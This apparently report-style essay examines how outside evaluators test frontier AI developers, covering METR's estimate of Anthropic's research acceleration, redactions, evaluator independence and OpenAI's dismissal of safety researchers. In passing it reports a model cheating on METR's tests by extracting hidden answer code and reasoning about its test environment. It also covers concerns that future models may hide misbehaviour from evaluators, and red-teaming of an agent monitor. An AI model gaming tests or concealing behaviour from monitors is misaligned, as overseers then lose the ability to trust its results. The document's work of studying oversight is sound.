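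Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR published a separate study based on much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, though with a wide margin of error, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

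The two findings are compatible, because the later study included newer models and not all of the speed-up came from AI. But they show why "consistent with external testing" can be weak support. Outside researchers can learn a good deal about what a model can do from five tasks, but they need a company's own data to work out how fast the company is progressing.

### Security, cost and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can see next-word probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design. A tester who has studied the safety filters knows how to get past them, and her notes would help attackers if leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry know-how from one to another.

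Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can log everything testers do and set their accounts to expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, testers can come to the developer's offices. Auditors in other industries already work under similar rules. Tlaie and Farrell note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, with access to source code. But they call on-site evaluation of AI models "currently unfeasible". Secure remote access to a model's internals is also still largely untested.

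The security objection is therefore reasonable for white-box access but much weaker for black-box access. If a company gave a dozen vetted testers black-box access and logged their requests, it would take far less risk than Anthropic accidentally took when its contractors used models without bioweapon filters.

Secrecy also makes outside researchers' work harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a second group of evaluators could study the same evidence under the same restrictions.

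Outside testing also takes staff time, and few employees may have experience arranging it. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and appointing one person to coordinate with the testers.

Delay is harder to avoid. Twenty business days is about four weeks, and the developer may change the model during that time, leaving the testers with results for a version it never releases. But developers sometimes use models internally for much longer than that before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Outsiders could start testing when staff start using the model, then repeat their most important tests on the final version. A company that can't wait could offer deeper access instead, since testers who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer runs to get a precise result.

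### What outsiders can't repeat

Nobody can re-run the attack on Hugging Face. Testers could put copies of the same agents in a similar setting, but if the copies behaved well, that might be because the settings differed. Tests of Anthropic's models would not have revealed that the filters were off on its contractors' platforms, because the fault was in the platforms.

Outsiders can't repeat a training run either. In a 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, far more than an evaluator could spend to see whether a second run produced the same unwanted behaviour. Versions of the model saved during training are a partial substitute, because they can show roughly when a behaviour appeared, though often not why.

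Testing also becomes less informative as models improve. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes. By the following spring, its range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR struggled to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

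The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
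| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust, so it had to rely partly on scores that OpenAI had shared from its own tests. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on those scores and the long-term trend in AI progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the test environment while METR was testing it. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore come from a safer model or from one that hides its behaviour better. METR thinks telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

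The difficulty remains in METR's newer tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on public models and described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

Outsiders, even governments, can't test a model if the developer refuses access. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to a New York Times report cited by R&D World. The Commission knew that this model existed, but outsiders may not know about every model a developer has trained. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR's November study also identified a model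 from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

Leaving out unreleased models can change the conclusion. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. But someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise didn't accelerate, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR could include the unreleased models because Anthropic had given it their scores.

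## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but is based at the developer, with access close to an employee's. She can read the records, run the models and question the people who trained them. If a number looks odd, she can ask about it the same day, whereas an outside reviewer has to guess which document to request.

### What embedded assessment involves

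*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators could work inside an AI developer, as inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An evaluator would have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their makers intended. If she asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

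Under this rule, an evaluator depends less on knowing what to ask for. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers got a fuller set of transcripts only after pointing out that the earlier data were incomplete.

The developer and the evaluator would agree on terms for access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection before the work starts. This timing helps the evaluator, because a developer negotiating after a bad finding already knows what it would like to keep secret.

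The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would read it first and could remove sensitive information, within narrow limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't cut a finding because it was unfavourable. She would also tell readers whether any cuts affected her conclusions.

Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the developer would then have to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and publish a plan showing which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The proposal does not let the evaluator stop a launch herself, and for now escalation ends within the company's own governance. The paper proposes that the most serious concerns should eventually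 go to a government if everything else has failed.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because the models change quickly. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. These are more likely to show how the company normally runs.

The earlier example of 1,000 models shows what an evaluator who can run new tests might add. The interested reader called 952 models safe, but 160 of them were dangerous. Even a perfect reader of the developer's files could find only 100 of these, which would leave 60 dangerous models among 852, or 7%. Suppose an embedded evaluator spots 80 of the 100, exposes 40 of the other 60 with her own tests, and never objects to a safe model. That leaves 40 dangerous models among 832, or 5%, the same as if a neutral reader had judged the models originally.

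Developers have reason to hesitate, because an evaluator working in the office will come across secrets she wasn't looking for and may uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can protect sensitive systems better when evaluators work on site than when they connect remotely. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and imposing cooling-off periods. These precautions are reasonable, but an evaluator supervised in a separate room is less likely to stumble on something that nobody thought to show her.

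A long stay could also make an evaluator less independent. After six months among people who all share an assumption, she may stop questioning it. Internal reviewers already tend to miss such assumptions.

### The first trials and Anthropic's tiers

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms at the time, but that was outside the scope of the assessment, which was about agent monitoring. An evaluator with a narrow brief can do good work and still miss a serious failure elsewhere in the company.

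Charnock and colleagues count the Hugging Face investigation as the second embedded assessment. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices and could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't test how it would behave in a slightly different situation.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is a much weaker commitment.

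The following month, Anthropic announced three access tiers that put this promise into practice. The top tier is for people working inside the company, and UA.News reported that six METR researchers had received employee-level access.

"Employee-level" access could mean several things, since employees don't all have the same access. An engineer working on the customer app may know little about how the next model is being trained. Charnock and colleagues' comparison with staff who assess risk is more useful because it ties access to what the evaluator needs for her work.

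### Anthropic's estimate in August

The most informative test of deep access so far was a project on the speed of Anthropic's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with data that outsiders normally never see. The project began before Amodei's commitment, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded evaluators.

Under Anthropic's safety framework, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can cross the threshold for automated AI research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

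The private version of the report was less certain. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

Anthropic had some basis for the public wording, because its best guess was "not yet" two. But readers of the public report couldn't tell how close that guess was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed it. It's hard to see how disclosing this would have helped a competitor. METR had read both versions, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

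Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in telling investors that it was progressing quickly. It also had an interest in not saying that it had crossed a safety threshold. "Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast" suited both interests. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the answer, though it doesn't show that the company chose it for convenience.

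### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews with staff.

METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Zvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records, measures of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, headcount, and spending on running AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

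METR also got a lot of help from two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR probably couldn't have understood the data in eleven weeks without them. But it relied on them to explain what the numbers meant, so any mistaken assumptions they held could have passed into METR's analysis.

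METR had not expected a clear acceleration, because research tends to get harder as it goes on and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. They still disagreed among themselves, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

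### What METR measured

The 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast the index had grown since October 2025 with its growth rate before then. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the central estimate is right, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in one year.

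The result is the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one, so it depends on both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index now rises 19 points a year and used to rise 10, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rate was 12 instead, the ratio is only 1.6. METR listed an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

METR's other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later jump look bigger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation weakens the case for a doubling at Anthropic, while the second makes the comparison with other companies less useful.

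AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model can improve quickly at these without improving as much at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment was pointless. But METR saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact.

METR looked for other explanations for the acceleration to work out how much of it AI had caused. It was confident that the company's training compute hadn't started growing faster. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement very uncertain.

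Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of AI's effect. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

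Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company would have sped up by less than twelvefold. Suppose half the time needed to build a better model goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the experiments, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

METR (2026) had also discounted the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic cited as reassurance about Opus 4.6. It therefore distrusted staff surveys whether they pointed towards safety or danger, which is some evidence that it wasn't favouring results that suited it.

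### Four estimates in three months

Anthropic published three estimates of its own between August and early November. The figures for the two system cards below come from Zvi.

| Estimate | Date | Author | Pace compared with before | Models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | August 2026 | Anthropic | Public version: less than 2. Private version: just below 2, possibly above | Models the company had by mid-July |
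| Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | Anthropic | At least 1.5 | Not the newest models that METR included |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | By early November 2026 | Anthropic | About 1.7 | Not the newest models that METR included |
| Independent assessment | 5 November 2026 | METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Released models and newer unreleased ones |

The figures from September to November aren't successive readings of the same quantity, so they don't establish the steady climb they appear to show. "At least 1.5" is compatible with 1.7, 1.9 or 2.5. The August figure was already close to two, and METR's interval is wide enough to include all of Anthropic's estimates.

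METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer models in its data, which can affect the estimate a lot because they come at the end of a short period. If progress had averaged 1.7 times the old rate for nine months and 1.9 times over the full twelve, it would have averaged 2.5 times the old rate in the last three. The estimates are far too rough to show that this happened, though METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

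The figures 1.7 and 1.9 differ because they come from different data, so the gap is poor evidence that a stake in the result influenced Anthropic's interpretation.

### Disagreements that more data would not settle

METR and Anthropic also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. METR used figures from the private August report to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but nobody can measure this kind of acceleration to within a few hundredths, so a reader who took "less than two" to mean safely below the threshold would have misunderstood the result.

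The companies' answers also depend on whether they measure the total speedup in progress or only the part caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Under Anthropic's framework, the total pace must double, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason, so 1.9 is the relevant figure. But in the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic said its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling. This sounds like a harder test to meet, because it seems to exclude progress from other causes.

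The word "sustained" also leaves room for judgement. METR measured a full year of faster progress, but thought AI wasn't initially responsible for most of it. Someone could reasonably say that AI hadn't yet driven a sustained doubling if "sustained" means a whole year, or that it had if a few months are enough.

The burden of proof matters most. If METR's interval is a fair guide to how likely different values are, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two, so the evidence neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. A developer can choose which of these two standards to apply, unless it has committed to one beforehand.

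When METR wrote that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold, it was judging the models the company had on 15 July. In November, after reading the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project team, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her view doesn't contradict the more cautious one about July, because by then the evidence included three more months of progress.

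METR could think this and still agree that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Similarly, a car's fuel light comes on with 50 kilometres left in the tank, so the fact that the car is still running is not a reason to ignore it.

The warning matters more if progress could speed up again. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good argument for long assessments, since a team that left after three weeks might have published a view it would later have changed.

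### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

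This disclosure makes the report more useful because readers know where the gaps are. But METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to interpret ambiguous evidence as well as report it accurately, without seeing the alternative interpretations.

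Anthropic said it made the cuts because details of what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. McCandlish added that this would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off, thought the company was right to make it, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

This is a stronger argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If a technique has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, publishing it could make other companies faster. But the argument could also justify withholding almost anything that would help outsiders judge the speed-up, since the best evidence of its size will often reveal its cause. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from the cuts, so readers can't tell how much it removed for safety and how much for its own advantage.

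The conclusions that Anthropic let METR publish, including METR's view that the public August report had understated the acceleration, make it less likely that the company was simply protecting its reputation. However, METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, according to KSL.

Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Brinsa complained that the public had received a verdict without the evidence. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but was willing to accept them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should read the full version.

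Zvi also thought METR was implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR described the missing evidence as especially informative. But informative evidence can also limit a conclusion, and METR was unsure what some of it meant, so the redacted pages might not all raise the estimate.

A second team with access to the unredacted report could reduce this reliance on METR's judgement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace has doubled, and each qualified team has a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly. If one team concludes that the pace has doubled, the reader should be 70% sure. If a second team independently agrees, she should be 84% sure. The increase would be smaller if both teams relied on the same two Anthropic researchers to explain the data.

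Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, Anthropic would have had a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and METR would have kept editorial control. METR might still have had to leave out much of the same material, because a technique that speeds up AI research is extremely sensitive. But Anthropic would have had to justify each cut under a rule agreed beforehand.

The plan also calls for a published response, and McCandlish promised something similar on 5 November. He said Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on how fast it was progressing, where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what it was doing to strengthen safety and security. The answer will depend heavily on how the company treats an estimate that it can't distinguish from two. When Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the older threshold, it published the argument about misalignment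 risk that crossing it would have required. If it did the same here, it wouldn't need to settle whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

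## Who chooses the reviewer, who pays, and who can cut the report

A developer can influence what an outside reviewer finds and publishes, even though she doesn't profit from a launch. The developer usually chooses her and may pay her or give her employer other work. It decides how long she can test a model and whether she can test the next one. It also employs the people she needs to talk to, and it may be able to cut or block her report. The developer's interests can therefore affect the review even if nobody asks her for a more favorable conclusion.

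### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

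The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system. They chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

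Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading would. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

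A pass became more reliable under the new system. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 readings were truly within the limit. The old auditors would have passed 89, 29 of them wrongly, so a reading that passed would have had a 33% chance of being over the limit. The new system would have passed 66, 6 of them wrongly, cutting that chance to 9%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held up when the researchers compared the same auditors in both groups of plants. Gujarat's existing auditors became more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

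The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show which ones caused the results. Duflo and colleagues think each change needed the others to be effective. For example, rechecking audits does little if auditors still win clients by being known as lenient.

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat under the new system | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
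| Who pays the reviewer | The plant | A central pool | Sometimes the developer, sometimes the reviewer's own organisation |
| Who repeats the measurements | Hardly anyone | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely |

The comparison with AI is loose. Nobody can check "very low risk" the way a second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later. Many of Gujarat's auditors must also have known their numbers were false, so the reform mostly corrected deliberate misreporting and might do less for a reviewer who sincerely misreads the evidence. Moore's experiments on auditors suggested that answering to somebody with a known preference matters more than who pays, so the choice of reviewer would be at least as important as payment.

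### Choosing a reviewer

A developer can benefit from choosing its reviewer even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of dangerous models, because they differ in skill and in how much evidence they want before they object. An evaluator chosen at random would catch 70% on average. A developer that always chose the one who catches the fewest would face objections to only half its dangerous models. Evaluators who wanted the work would also notice who kept getting it, which would give them a reason to object less often.

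There is little sign so far that developers have chosen reviewers for being lenient. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access. OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called these good picks but criticized the terms. But a developer can still switch to a softer reviewer the next year, after seeing what a tough one wrote.

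A developer can also choose the individual reviewers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It is reasonable for a company to vet visitors to its offices for security, but it could also use that power to refuse a difficult reviewer.

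### Money and other business

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, doing the work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such funding would be close to Gujarat's central pool.

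The fee may matter less than Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group helps sell Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned the potential conflict. Faculty's staff may well write exactly what they find, but a harsh report could cost other parts of Accenture far more than the evaluation earns. To limit this kind of conflict, American law restricts what else financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

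The same concern applies, in a milder form, to Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's work and will use the findings to improve OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which is useful but isn't a check on OpenAI's conclusions.

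METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It has other funding, so a developer can't threaten its income directly. CNBC reported that METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

A developer can still withhold access, and METR admits that this affects it. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that working with non-public models and getting free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with other AI company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, because readers can't tell whether an evaluator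 that discloses nothing has fewer.

### The price of being invited back

Evaluators have little to evaluate without access to a developer's next model, so the developer can set terms without making a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, although the standard SecureBio follows says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Someone at Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

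Anthropic's tiers of access also put a subtler pressure on reviewers. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. A probation period makes sense for a firm the company hasn't worked with before, but it means Anthropic is assessing SecureBio during the review.

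### What the evaluators asked for

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for bringing evaluators inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter on 18 September, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators in.

Evaluators should be independent. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and terms. A company should be able to remove material only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. Each company should bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements,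 including those with the company's own staff. Evaluators should also have direct access to the company's board.

The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The last condition is the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to break the letter's condition on other business, which would make a firm like Accenture choose between selling Anthropic's products and evaluating them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to meeting the letter's conditions. Many of the signatories work for evaluation groups, which would benefit from these conditions but would also be restricted by them.

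### The October dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking that control on 5 October.

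The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in technology contracts, but here the information a company considers secret may also show how dangerous its model is.

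Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

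These replies don't quite contradict the Reuters story, which described what the companies had wanted on 5 October rather than what they wanted when asked. One source said Anthropic's talks had already moved on by 8 October. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits.

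The right to object in public makes a redaction riskier for the developer. If METR says nothing about a cut, readers can infer that it probably thought the cut was fair. When METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed three weeks later, readers at least knew METR wanted to say more than it could.

OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers likewise allow time for a fix before they publish a flaw that criminals could use. The case for delay is weaker for a finding such as "the company's tests can't rule out deception", which gives an attacker little to exploit. A delay of a few weeks could also mean that the finding is published after the launch it was meant to inform.

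### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, and never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it did not specify what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety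 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it has never fired anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

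Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with a bad case would stay silent, but so might one with a good case, for legal reasons or out of consideration for the people it had fired. The researchers' account is more specific, but they may not know, or may not have told, everything the investigation found.

The three had also written to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz was pleased with the statement but pointed out that OpenAI would have said the same even if it didn't mean it, so the statement was almost no evidence that it did.

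The dismissals can discourage other staff whichever account is true. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, will probably say less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI will hear fewer of the remarks that help them decide where to look. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

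### OpenAI's terms in November

OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, which Balesni and Korbak had feared it would use as a reason to pull back. Under the agreements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

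Some of this work covers unreleased models and models in training, but it is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

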